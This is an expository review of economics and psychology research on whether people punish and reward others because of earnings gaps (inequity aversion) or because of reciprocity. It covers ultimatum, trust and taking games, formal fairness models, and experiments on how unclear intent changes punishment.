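# Payoff Comparison and Direct Reciprocity When Another Person's Intent Is Unclear

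## What does it mean to compare payoffs, and what does it mean to reciprocate?

People will give up money to reward those who help them and punish those who harm them, even when the other person is a stranger they will never meet again. Payoff comparison and direct reciprocity could each explain this. In payoff comparison, a person compares their earnings with someone else's and acts on the difference. In direct reciprocity, a person responds to how someone treated them, repaying help with help and harm with harm. Both motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so economists and psychologists have had to design experiments to separate the two. Telling them apart is harder when the other person's intent is unclear.

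Suppose you have 70 cents and a stranger takes 20 of them. You may mind the loss and the fact that the stranger chose to cause it, or you may mind ending up with less money than the stranger. If the stranger also started with 70 cents, both complaints apply. If the stranger started with only 10 cents, you end up with 50 and the stranger with 30. You have still lost 20 cents to a deliberate act, but you have more than the stranger, so someone who cared only about falling behind would have nothing to complain about.

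Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, tested this case with 560 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One player always began with $0.70, and the other began with $0.10, $0.30 or $0.70 and could take $0.20 from the first. The victim could then pay $0.10 to remove $0.30 from the taker.

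| Taker starts with | After the taking (victim / taker) | If the victim then punishes (victim / taker) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.50 / $0.30 | $0.40 / $0.00 |
| $0.30 | $0.50 / $0.50 | $0.40 / $0.20 |
| $0.70 | $0.50 / $0.90 | $0.40 / $0.60 |

The victim loses the same 20 cents in every row, so a person who wants to return harm has the same reason to punish in all three. A person who dislikes being behind has a reason only in the bottom row, where punishing cuts the gap from 40 cents to 20. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish because of the gap rather than to return harm, but others have since disputed this.

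In most situations, payoff comparison and reciprocity are harder to separate. Suppose four people in a group project each hold 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one person contributes nothing, the three contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. Each contributor is now 8 tokens worse off than under full cooperation and 20 tokens behind the free rider. If a contributor then pays to punish the free rider, an observer cannot tell whether the aim was to even out earnings, to hurt the free rider, or both, as Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) point out in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*.

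### The two motives

Payoff comparison means judging an outcome by how one's own earnings compare with another person's, whatever caused the difference. A gap counts the same whether it came from a lottery or a theft. The best-known form is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal earnings. Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, describe an inequity-averse person as wanting to raise other people's earnings when these fall below a fair benchmark and to lower them when they rise above it. People can dislike having less than the other person (disadvantageous inequity aversion) or having more (advantageous inequity aversion), and the two do not always occur together. Suarez, Benvenuti and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocity With Unequal Payoffs*, describe a study in India and Canada in which children refused to receive less than a partner whatever they had done beforehand,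 but refused to receive more only after the pair had worked together on a shared task.

Comparing payoffs is also broader than wanting equality. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that many punishers want to catch up with the target or get ahead, and someone who wants to widen a lead is also comparing payoffs. Fehr and Fischbacher list colleagues, relatives, trading partners and neighbours as people we might compare ourselves with. In a two-person experiment the other player is the obvious choice, but outside the laboratory the choice is less clear.

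Payoff comparison looks odd as a complete account of anyone's behaviour. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, imagines a tourist who lets a pickpocket go because the thief is still the poorer of the two. When the tourist returns home, a local man assaults the tourist only for being better off. Marczyk admits that the story exaggerates. It counts against the idea that people do nothing but compare payoffs, but leaves open how much they compare payoffs alongside other motives.

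Direct reciprocity means responding in kind to an action aimed at oneself. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, use "positive reciprocity" for repaying kindness and "negative reciprocity" for retaliating. They exclude altruism, which is kindness that does not depend on what the other person did, and favours that people return only in the hope of receiving another. Biologists tend to define reciprocity differently. Suarez and colleagues start from Robert Trivers, for whom reciprocity is help for someone who can return it later, so the prospect of meeting again is central. In the broad sense, direct reciprocity covers both single encounters and lasting relationships.

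To reciprocate an action, people must first decide whether it was kind or hostile, and definitions of reciprocity differ on how they do this. For Raihani and McAuliffe, reciprocators compare the result with what they expected to have, regardless of the other person's earnings. Fehr and Fischbacher say that people judge an action by the fairness of both its consequences and the intention behind it, and that they infer the intention by comparing the division of money the other person brought about with the alternatives available to that person. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, also count both fair shares and fair intentions as parts of kindness. On this view, comparing payoffs is part of reciprocity.

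The taker who began with 10 cents turned a 70/10 split into a more equal 50/30 split. This is plainly a harm by Raihani and McAuliffe's standard, but it is hard to call hostile by Fehr and Fischbacher's. So a victim who does not retaliate may be indifferent to harm, or may be a reciprocator who saw no hostility.

### The games

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few games that people play for real money. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) is a full guide to them.

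The dictator game is the simplest. One person receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a recipient who cannot respond. Dictators give away about 30% on average, and around a third give nothing. Since the recipient has done nothing to the dictator, the gift cannot be a repayment.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a fixed sum with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher report that responders reject offers below 20% of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to make the proposer lose 8. This punishes a mean offer, and it also makes the two payoffs equal, at zero.

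The trust game and the gift-exchange game test whether people repay kindness. In the trust game, a trustor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. If both start with 10 and the trustor sends everything, the trustee holds 40 and the trustor nothing. Returning 20 would both repay the trust and equalise earnings. In the gift-exchange game, an employer offers a wage, and a worker who accepts it chooses how much costly effort to supply. No contract enforces the effort, so a selfish worker would supply the minimum. On average, workers supply more effort when the wage is higher, but this average combines workers who reciprocate (often around 40%, sometimes over half) with a substantial group who never do.

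The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. In Fehr and Fischbacher's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people start with £10 each and can keep it or transfer it to the other, and the experimenter triples any transfer. If both transfer, they earn £30 each, and if both keep, they earn £10 each. If only one transfers, that person ends with nothing and the other with £40. In the simultaneous version, neither player knows the other's choice, so each has to guess. In the sequential version, the second mover sees the first mover's choice before responding. The public goods game is the same dilemma for a group, as in the four-person project with 20 tokens each. Some players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if, or to the extent that, others do. Experimenters often add a stage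 in which players see each other's contributions and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

The taking game with punishment comes from the moonlighting game, in which the first mover can give money to the second mover or take money from them, and the second mover can repay the first mover or pay to punish them. Raihani and McAuliffe simplified this so that the first mover only chooses whether to take, and the second mover only chooses whether to punish.

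How costly punishment changes relative payoffs depends on the fee-to-fine ratio, meaning what punishment costs the punisher compared with what it takes from the target. In Raihani and McAuliffe's game the ratio is 1:3, so a victim who spends 10 cents takes 30 from the taker and improves their position relative to the taker by 20. At 1:1 both lose the same amount, so punishment is useless to someone who only wants to close the gap. Raihani and Bshary complain that experimenters usually set the fine above the fee, which lets players compete over earnings in a game meant to test something else.

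### Four ways in which intent can be unclear

In most of these games the second mover knows exactly what the other person did, but outside the laboratory people seldom know that much. Doubt about motives might push them toward comparing payoffs, since earnings are often easier to see than intentions, though that depends on what exactly is unclear. Raihani and Bshary doubt that real punishers can usually tell what strategy another person is following, and they cite theoretical models in which punishing based on relative payoffs works as well as, or better than, punishing based on an inferred strategy.

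Intent can also be unclear because experimenters add noise, random events that sometimes change a choice or an amount, so that a bad result no longer proves a bad choice. Dato and Friehe (2024), in *Reciprocity*, let the first mover choose only the odds. One option gave an 80% chance that the first mover would hold 14 points and the second mover 10, and the other gave an 80% chance of 10 and 18. Either result could follow either choice. Second movers responded to every combination of choice and result, so the effects of the two could be separated while second movers still knew what had been chosen. If the choice had been concealed, a second mover who saw 14 against 10, and who thought kind and unkind choices equally common, should have put the odds at four to one that the choice was unkind. The second mover would still have seen the four-point gap. When the choice is hidden, this kind of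 noise therefore weakens the grounds for reciprocity but does not affect payoff comparison.

Not knowing the other person's resources has different effects from not knowing their options. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered $2 without knowing whether the proposer is dividing $4 or $20. Thielmann and colleagues note that judging the fairness of the offer then becomes difficult, if not impossible. The responder cannot tell whether the proposer was generous or who would end up ahead, so both reciprocity and payoff comparison lack a clear basis. In the taking game, hidden resources can even prevent payoff comparison while leaving the other person's act clear, which reverses the usual expectation. A victim who did not know whether the taker began with 10 cents or 70 would know exactly what the taker did to them, but not which of them was now richer. When options are hidden, the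 responder can compare the payoffs but lacks the information to judge the choice. An offer of 2 out of 10 looks mean until the responder learns that the only other offer the rules allowed was zero.

Researchers often isolate the effect of intention by comparing how people respond to someone's decision with how they respond to the same result from a random draw. Second movers who don't know which of the two they face cannot tell whether there is any intention to respond to, but they can still compare earnings, as long as a real person keeps the money. In some experiments, the other player does not exist. Suarez and colleagues had a computer program play the partner's part while an assistant behind a partition occasionally dragged a chair and wrote on paper so that participants would believe the partner was real. A participant who saw through the deception would have had no one to repay or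 compare earnings with.

A helpful act may also have served the helper. Thielmann and colleagues observe that trustors who expect to get back more than they send may be acting out of greed. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40% on average, while dictators, whose offers cannot be rejected, give about 30%. Part of what looks like generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore probably an attempt to avoid rejection, and a responder cannot tell how large that part is in any one offer. Fehr and Gächter note that supermarket customers find it hard to accept a free sample from a smiling attendant without buying something, though presumably few of them think it was given out of friendship. Such mixed motives affect how much gratitude the act deserves, but they do not make the earnings any harder to see.

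### Why strangers, and why only once

Most of the experiments use one-shot games between anonymous people, because motives are hard to infer from behaviour in a lasting relationship. Even a purely selfish person would punish a cheat in the hope of better treatment later, and return a favour in the hope of receiving another. Andersson and colleagues played their public goods game once, and told participants about the punishment stage only after everyone had contributed, so the threat of punishment could not have influenced the contributions. Fehr and Gächter ran six rounds but formed new groups each time, so that nobody met another player twice.

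Critics reply that people may carry habits from ordinary life, where they meet again, into a laboratory where they do not. Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people can tell the difference. Their 72 responders played series of ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent. In one condition, proposers knew nothing about a responder's past. In the other, they saw the full record, so a reputation for toughness would be profitable. Slightly more than 80% of responders held out for higher offers when the record was visible, and only one person changed significantly in the opposite direction. This shows that people notice when their reputation is at stake. It is weaker evidence that habit plays no part when reputation is not at stake, since a person can adjust to an incentive and still bring some everyday indignation to games where the record is hidden.

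One-shot games also make unclear intent harder to interpret. As Suarez and colleagues stress, lasting contact lets people learn about and predict each other's behaviour. A single bad turn by a friend can therefore pass as an accident. The second mover in a one-shot game sees only one result and has no past behaviour to compare it with.

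## What do the theories predict when the intention is unclear?

Economists disagree about whether comparing earnings alone explains how a second mover responds. In one family of theories, people care only about who ends up with what. In the other, they respond to how kind or unkind the first mover was, so it matters whether they can tell what the first mover intended.

### Theories in which only earnings count

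Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed the best-known model of inequity aversion. In a two-person game, someone who earns x while the other person earns y has the utility

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The first max term is how far the person is behind, and α is its weight. The second is how far they are ahead, and β is its weight. At most one of the terms is above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 but below 1. Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At a β of 1, they would be willing to throw away a dollar to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. α has no upper limit.

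α also sets the price that someone will pay to punish. A person who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other person more than (1 + α)/α dollars. With an α of 4, anything above $1.25 is enough. In the taking game, the victim who ends with 50 cents against the taker's 90 can remove three cents for each cent spent, so punishing is worthwhile if α is above 0.5. The formula has no term for how the gap arose. A victim with an α of 0.6 would pay to punish a thief, and would pay just as readily to cut down a lottery winner.

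*ERC* (short for equity, reciprocity and competition; Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000) also assumes that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) explains that standing in this model means a person's share of everyone's total earnings, and that for any given amount of money people are happiest with the average share. The victim with 50 cents has 36% of the total of 140. Punishing leaves the victim with 40 cents, or 40% of the total of 100, which is less money but a fairer share.

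The two models agree in that case, but they can make different predictions. Suppose punishing cost 10 cents and removed only 15 from the other player's payoff. The gap would shrink from 40 cents to 35, so in Fehr and Schmidt's model a victim with an α above 2 would still pay to punish. But the victim's share would fall slightly, from 35.7% to 34.8%, so in Ockenfels and Bolton's model no victim would. The difference matters more in groups, because Fehr and Schmidt's players compare themselves with each other player, while Ockenfels and Bolton's compare themselves with the group average. Fehr and Schmidt object that if players compared themselves with the average, a contributor below it could improve their standing just as well by punishing another contributor as by punishing the free rider, which is not what people do.

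Theories in which people care only about final earnings also cannot explain some experimental results. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game by John List in which the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something, most often $2.50. When List added an option to take $1 from the recipient, only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. Under these theories, the new option would not make a dictator who preferred giving $2.50 switch to giving nothing. The available options seem to affect how people see their choice.

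Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter, but left them out of their model because including them requires a much harder kind of game theory. They also pointed out that α might already contain a reaction to intentions. People usually infer a bad intention from an unequal result, so someone who wants to punish bad intentions will behave as if they disliked being behind. Responders hold out for more when a proposer chose the offer than when a random device did, and Fehr and Schmidt took this to mean that α probably differs between the two conditions. An α estimated from ordinary ultimatum games therefore probably overstates how much people dislike being behind when intentions play no part.

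### Three ways to measure kindness

Matthew Rabin published the first formal model of reciprocity in 1993, for two players who move at the same time. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended it in 2004 to larger groups and to games in which players take turns. *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) describes the measure of kindness that the two models share. A player's kindness to another person is the amount they gave that person minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger leave out options that waste money for everyone, so that nobody looks kind merely for avoiding them. In the taking game, the taker could leave the victim with 70 cents or with 50. The midpoint is 60, so taking has a kindness of −10, however much the taker earns.

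In these models, kindness also depends on beliefs. A proposer who offers half the money but expects the responder to reject it has not really offered anything. To judge the offer, the responder therefore has to consider what response the proposer expected. Rabin's version makes wrong predictions when players take turns. Fehr and Schmidt note that in the sequential prisoner's dilemma it allows a second mover to cooperate even after the first mover has defected, and rules out conditional cooperation. In experiments, almost nobody cooperates after a defection, and conditional cooperation is typical.

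Falk and Fischbacher joined the two motives in one model. They define kindness as an outcome term multiplied by an intention factor. The outcome term is one's own earnings minus the other person's. The intention factor is 1 if the other person had a real alternative. For an unkind act, this means that they could have left one better off, and for a kind act, that they could have left one worse off. Without such an alternative, the factor is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Someone with an ε of 1 responds to a gap whether or not anybody chose it, and someone with an ε of 0 responds only to a gap that somebody chose. Utility is then

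U = own earnings + r × (kindness received) × (change one makes to the other's earnings)

where r is the strength of the person's reciprocity. If the kindness is negative, reducing the other person's earnings multiplies two negative numbers and raises utility.

The two ways of measuring kindness give very different verdicts on the taking game. The table supposes that the taker expects no punishment.

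| Taker starts with | After the taking (victim / taker) | Kindness, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Kindness, Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.50 / $0.30 | −10 | +20ε |
| $0.30 | $0.50 / $0.50 | −10 | 0 |
| $0.70 | $0.50 / $0.90 | −10 | −40 |

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the victim has the same grievance in every row. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, the victim has a grievance only in the last row, and in the first row is slightly grateful to someone who took 20 cents. That prediction is hard to believe, and it arises because the model uses equal earnings as its only standard of fairness. Punishment that follows the earnings gap, as Raihani and McAuliffe reported, therefore fits Falk and Fischbacher's version of reciprocity as well as it fits inequity aversion.

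Falk and Fischbacher based their intention factor on a questionnaire. They asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person was dividing 10 Swiss francs between the two of them, and to rate each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). The students rated an offer of 2 francs at −71.9 when the other person could choose any whole-franc split, −31.5 when 2 francs was the only possible offer, and −9.1 when the other person could only have offered less. The effect was weaker for a generous offer of 8 francs, which they rated at 62.0 with a free choice and 41.1 with no choice. The students evidently cared about both the money and the choice. But the model assigns the same intention factor, ε, whether the other person had no alternative or only worse ones, although the students rated these two cases considerably differently. The students were also rating imaginary offers,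 with no real money at stake.

In the ultimatum game, the model predicts that responders accept low offers more often when a random device makes them, but still reject some. Let the whole sum be 1 and the offer be c, with c below one half. By rejecting, the responder loses c and takes 1 − c away from the proposer, and the desire to do that grows with the gap between their shares, 1 − 2c. In equilibrium, the responder accepts with probability c / [r(1 − 2c)(1 − c)], or always if this exceeds 1. If a random device makes the offer, εr replaces r. With r = 2 and ε = 0.2, the values Falk and Fischbacher use to plot their prediction, the responder accepts an offer of 10% of the sum about 7% of the time if the proposer chose it and about 35% of the time if it was random. For an offer of 20%, the acceptance rates are about 21% and 100%.

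### Actions as evidence of character

In David Levine's 1998 model, people differ in how altruistic or spiteful they are, and they treat altruists better than spiteful people. The model has no standard of kindness. Capraro and colleagues give the weight that a person puts on another's earnings as (a + λb)/(1 + λ), where a is the person's own altruism, b is the other person's, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the other person's character matters. A positive weight leads to generosity and a negative one to punishment. Since nobody can observe b directly, people have to infer it from what the other person does.

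Suppose the victim in the taking game is neither altruistic nor spiteful (a = 0) and λ is 1. Paying 10 cents to remove 30 is then worthwhile only if the weight is below −1/3. If the taker is either spiteful (b = −0.9) or indifferent to others (b = 0), the victim should punish only if the probability of spite is above 0.74. But taking the money is poor evidence of spite, because anyone who values their own cent more than a stranger's would take it. Levine's model therefore covers acts that might be either hostile or merely self-interested, and in this game it predicts little punishment unless victims are spiteful themselves or suspect spite from the outset. The relative earnings of victim and taker don't affect this prediction. Levine found that the model fitted ultimatum and prisoner's dilemma data quite well, but Fehr and Schmidt note that it cannot explain why dictators give.

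### Testing the measures of kindness

Hinz and Nicklisch compared the two measures of kindness directly. In 2013 and 2014 they had 496 Hamburg students play twelve small ultimatum games online, 427 of them as responders. Every game allowed the proposer to keep 8 and offer 2. Only the other options changed. A model that looks only at final earnings predicts the same rejection rate for this offer every time. These are six of the seven simplest games:

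| Proposer's other option (proposer, responder) | Kindness of (8, 2), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Intention factor, Falk and Fischbacher | Responders rejecting (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ε | 35% |
| (9, 1) | +0.5 | ε | 32% |
| (3, 7) | −2.5 | 1/3, or ε if larger | 48% |
| (3, 4) | −1.0 | 5/6, or ε if larger | 49% |
| (7, 3) | −0.5 | 1 | 55% |
| (5, 5) | −1.5 | 1 | 57% |

The fractions come from a fuller version of Falk and Fischbacher's model. If the only friendlier option would have put the proposer behind, the proposer is partly excused. Offering (3, 7) would have left the proposer 4 behind, while (8, 2) leaves the responder 6 behind, so the factor drops from 1 to 1 − 4/6.

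Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure predicted rejections poorly. It counts an offer of 2 as kind when the only alternative was 1, yet 32% of responders rejected that offer. The unkindest case by their measure, where the proposer could have offered 7, led to fewer rejections than the case where the proposer could have offered 3. Falk and Fischbacher's factor put the games in roughly the right order, though it failed to predict that (3, 7) and (3, 4) would produce nearly the same rejection rate.

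It did less well when proposers had four options. The factor was 1 in all five of these games, because the proposer could always have offered 4 or 5, but rejection rates differed. They were 48–50% when two of the proposer's three other options were worse for the responder than the offer of 2, and 59–62% when at most one was. Responders seem to have judged the offer by its place among all the options, not only against the best one, so Hinz and Nicklisch suggest using the median option as the standard.

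The 35% rejection rate when the proposer had no choice suggests that the gap alone matters a good deal, since the highest rate in any game was 62%. Low stakes may have inflated both figures. The experimenters paid only one pair in ten, for one randomly drawn game, so a responder could expect to earn less than a euro from the whole session and lost very little by rejecting. Responders also always knew what the proposer could have done, so the experiment does not show how people respond to an intention they cannot work out.

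### Reciprocity between people who do not know each other's motives

Rabin, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, and Falk and Fischbacher all assume that players know how strongly the others care about reciprocity. Sohn and Wu (2021), in *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, drop that assumption from Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. Each player knows how much they themselves care about reciprocity, but only the probabilities of how much others care. Someone may therefore be kind to a person who turns out not to deserve it. Sohn and Wu measure an act's kindness by how much a player could expect it to benefit the other person, not by how much it actually does.

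Uncertainty of this kind can strengthen reciprocity. If the first mover in the sequential prisoner's dilemma transfers the £10, a reciprocal second mover will transfer back and end with £30, while a selfish one will end with £40. A first mover who knows that the second mover is reciprocal expects the transfer to raise the second mover's earnings from £10 to £30. A first mover who thinks there is a 40% chance that the second mover is selfish expects it to raise them to £34. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness as half the increase, so the uncertainty raises it from 10 to 12. The first mover took a risk, and a reciprocal second mover appreciates it. Sohn and Wu find that when most second movers are reciprocal, cooperation can be more likely between strangers than between people who know each other's motives.

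The effect does not hold in every game. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, where neither player sees the other take a risk first, Sohn and Wu show that when the gain from defecting is modest, people who know each other's motives cooperate more than strangers do, and that in some cases even a little uncertainty eliminates cooperation. When the gain is large, knowing each other's motives can reduce cooperation.

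This work concerns doubt about how the other person will respond, not about what they meant by something they have already done. Alexander Sebald's 2010 model, which Sohn and Wu summarise, comes closer to addressing doubt about intent. It lets players leave a decision to chance, for instance by flipping a coin. Others then hold them less responsible for the result, so a player can use a coin to reduce retaliation for a bad outcome. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich have since modelled the opposite case, in which kindness may be self-serving.

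### An illustration

None of these models was written for a victim who simply cannot tell whether a harm was deliberate, but a simple combination of them shows what to expect. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not estimates from data. As in the taking game, a victim with 50 can pay 10 to remove 30 from a taker with 90, which closes 20 of the gap. Let α be the weight on being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Let ρ be the value to the victim of each unit removed from someone who meant harm, and p the probability that the taking was deliberate. Punishing is worthwhile if

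20α + 30ρp > 10

With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the left side is 6 + 15p, so the victim punishes if p is above about 0.27. If both have 50 after the taking, the first term is zero because there is no gap to close. A victim who doesn't mind being ahead then punishes only if 15p is more than 10, which means p above about 0.67. Punishing would put the victim 20 ahead, so a victim who dislikes being ahead punishes only at a higher p. With β = 0.1, p has to be above 0.8.

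| Probability that the taking was deliberate | Benefit of punishing when behind (50 / 90) | Benefit of punishing when level (50 / 50) | Who pays the 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 15 | Both victims |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | Only the victim who is behind |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Neither |

When the intention is certain, this victim punishes whether or not there is a gap. At even odds, the victim punishes only if there is a gap. When the taking was almost certainly an accident, this victim lets it go in both cases, but one with an α above 0.5 would still punish when behind, because closing the gap is worth the cost by itself. Doubt weakens the reciprocal motive but not the comparison motive. In the experiments, people should therefore punish less overall as intent becomes less clear, and the punishment that remains should depend more on the gap in earnings. Similarly, doubt about a kind act should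 reduce gratitude but not the discomfort of having more than the person who helped.

This prediction depends on adding the two motives together, whereas Falk and Fischbacher multiply them. Averaging the intention factor in their model over the two possibilities gives p + (1 − p)ε. For a victim who is 40 behind and has an ε of 0.3, the unkindness then falls from 40 when p is 1 to 26 when p is 0.5. For a victim who is level with the taker, it is zero at any p. In this version, victims punish only in response to a gap, even when the harm is clearly intended, and doubt only weakens that response. The two versions' predictions therefore differ most for victims who are level with the taker or ahead. If such victims punish clearly intended harm but stop when the intention is doubtful, the additive version is right.

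It also depends on α measuring only dislike of the gap. If α already includes resentment, as Fehr and Schmidt allowed, doubt will reduce it too. Dislike of gaps may not drive punishment at all. Capraro and colleagues cite a large experiment by Chapman and others in which eight measures of social behaviour fell into three almost unrelated groups: altruism, punishment and inequity aversion. If people who dislike gaps are no more likely than others to punish, the first term in the inequality may be small.

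Victims may infer p, the probability that the act was deliberate, from the payoff gap. A taker who ends up far ahead looks more likely to have meant harm than one who ends up level, so victims could punish larger gaps more because they infer intent from them, even if they don't dislike inequality. An experiment can avoid this by telling victims p, or by using chance to create part of the gap before anyone makes a choice.

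## Do people punish the harm done to them or the gap in earnings?

Many people in punishment experiments never pay to punish anyone. Among those who do, some punish a theft even when they still have as much as the thief or more, but roughly twice as many punish a theft that leaves them with less. People punish much less when someone earns more than they do at no cost to them. Researchers still dispute whether harm or the earnings gap is the more common motive, and much of the dispute comes from differences in how they priced punishment and counted punishers.

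### Punishment that cannot close the gap

At a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:1, punishment lowers both players' earnings equally, so someone who only wants to close the gap should never punish. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (2005) with 213 students in Zurich, who played a three-person prisoner's dilemma once. If all three cooperated, each earned 36 tokens. If one defected, the defector earned 44 and the two cooperators earned 24 each. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. For 120 students, each token spent removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3.33 from a cooperator. For the other 93, it removed one token from either.

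| Who punishes whom | Punishers who can change the gap | Punishers who cannot (1:1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Cooperators kept punishing defectors at 1:1, when punishing could not narrow the gap in earnings. Those who punished still took away about 8 tokens, although this cost them roughly 2.5 times as much as before. More than a third of defectors punished when it improved their standing against the target, but only one in 46 did so at 1:1. Falk and colleagues call the defectors' punishment spite. It is also a competitive form of payoff comparison, since defectors rarely paid to punish unless they could gain on the target.

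The discount on punishing cooperators tested Ockenfels and Bolton's idea that people compare themselves with the group as a whole. Someone who does that should punish a cooperator because it costs less. Only 5 of the 73 cooperators did so, and all five also punished defectors.

In a three-person group, though, punishment can make earnings more equal overall even when it doesn't narrow the gap between the punisher and the defector. Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each, the defector has 44, and one cooperator spends 8 tokens to remove 8 from the defector. The three now have 16, 24 and 36. The punisher is still 20 tokens behind the defector, but the standard deviation of the group's earnings has fallen from 9.4 to 8.2, so a punisher who wanted a more equal group might count this as an improvement. Bone and Raihani (2015) avoided this problem by using pairs in their study of revenge and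 equality as motives for punishment.

In one version of the taking game, played by 4,912 people in the United States recruited through Mechanical Turk, the victim began with $1.10 and the other player could take $0.20. The victim could then buy up to four units of punishment at 5 cents each. Each unit removed 5 cents from the other player for some victims and 15 cents for others. When a unit removed 5 cents, both players lost the same amount, so punishment could not change the gap between them. In that condition, 3% of victims punished a partner who had taken nothing, 6% punished a thief who ended up level with them or poorer, and 10% punished a thief who ended up richer. The difference between 6% and 10% could be chance, but victims were clearly more likely to punish thieves than partners who had taken nothing. This suggests that a few people will pay for revenge even when it does not narrow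 the gap in earnings.

That is far fewer than the 60% of cooperators in Zurich. No experiment has compared the two games directly, so the reason is uncertain. The Zurich cooperators had given up earnings for the sake of the group, and the defector had profited from that. The online victims had only been given some money and lost a little of it to a stranger. The Zurich students also played in a laboratory for about $18 each, while the online players played for around a dollar.

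Someone who pays to punish at 1:1 must want something other than a smaller gap, but someone who refuses may still want revenge. For example, a victim who values a cent of the thief's loss at half a cent of their own money would refuse at 1:1 and accept at 1:3. The 6% is therefore the share of victims with a strong taste for revenge, and more would presumably take revenge at a lower price.

Punishers might also want to teach the other person a lesson, which would be a reason to punish at 1:1 even if they took no pleasure in the harm itself. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled out this motive by hiding some punishments from their targets. In their trust game, 111 men in Zurich could pay to reduce the earnings of trustees who returned 0%, 25% or 50% of the money entrusted to them. Trustees did not know how much the experimenters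 had multiplied the money by, so they could not tell from their final payment whether anyone had punished them. Punishers knew which of their fines the trustee would hear about.

Even when the trustee would never find out, punishers spent more on punishing trustees who returned nothing than on punishing fairer ones, and they spent more still when the trustee would find out. Each fine cost the punisher half of what it took from the trustee, so hidden punishment could also have narrowed a gap in earnings. But punishers spent less when a computer had picked the same return, which suggests that the gap was not their only concern. Few admitted to wanting revenge. On a five-point scale, they rated retribution as a motive at 1.75 on average and deterrence at 3.06, and the retribution ratings were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment.

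### The same theft with different gaps

Raihani and McAuliffe did the opposite, keeping the loss at 20 cents and changing how much money the thief started with. Across all three starting sums, 24.4% of players punished a partner who stole from them, and 11.7% punished a partner who took nothing. Theft raised punishment only when it left the thief ahead, with 90 cents to the victim's 50. When theft left the victim ahead or level, players punished thieves and non-thieves at about the same rate.

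Bone and Raihani's larger experiment contradicted this. Among players who could remove 15 cents from a partner for every 5 they spent, 4% punished a partner who took nothing, 19% punished a thief who ended up no richer than they were, and 34% punished a thief who ended up richer. Theft alone raised the punishment rate by 15 percentage points, and ending up poorer than the thief raised it by another 15.

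The amounts that victims chose are also evidence about motive. Each unit of punishment closed 10 cents of the gap, so victims who were behind could buy exactly enough to draw level. The 130 who punished while behind chose the equalising amount more often than any other, and about equally often whether it cost a little or a lot. Victims at 1:1, who could not equalise earnings, chose those amounts less often. Punishers who were already level or ahead usually bought the harshest punishment available. Revenge would explain that, since it may be more satisfying when it hurts more, but so would a wish to get further ahead, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two.

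In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) tried to find out why the first two experiments had different results. The starting sum might have mattered, because a fall from $1.10 to $0.90 changes the first digit and may feel larger than a fall from $0.70 to $0.50. The price might also have mattered, since victims in the earlier experiment had to give up a larger share of their money to punish. The researchers gave 1,200 victims starting sums of $0.70, $1.10 or $1.30 and kept the amount stolen and the fee-to-fine ratio the same. Among victims who still had at least as much as the thief after the theft, 12, 16 and 10 of about 99 in each group punished, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

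The victims' country made a much larger difference. The 2012 players came from India and the United States, while Bone and Raihani recruited only Americans.

| Victims in the 2016 experiment | Punish a thief who is level or poorer | Punish a thief who is richer |
|---|---|---|
| United States (962) | 11% | 27% |
| India (176) | 19% | 50% |

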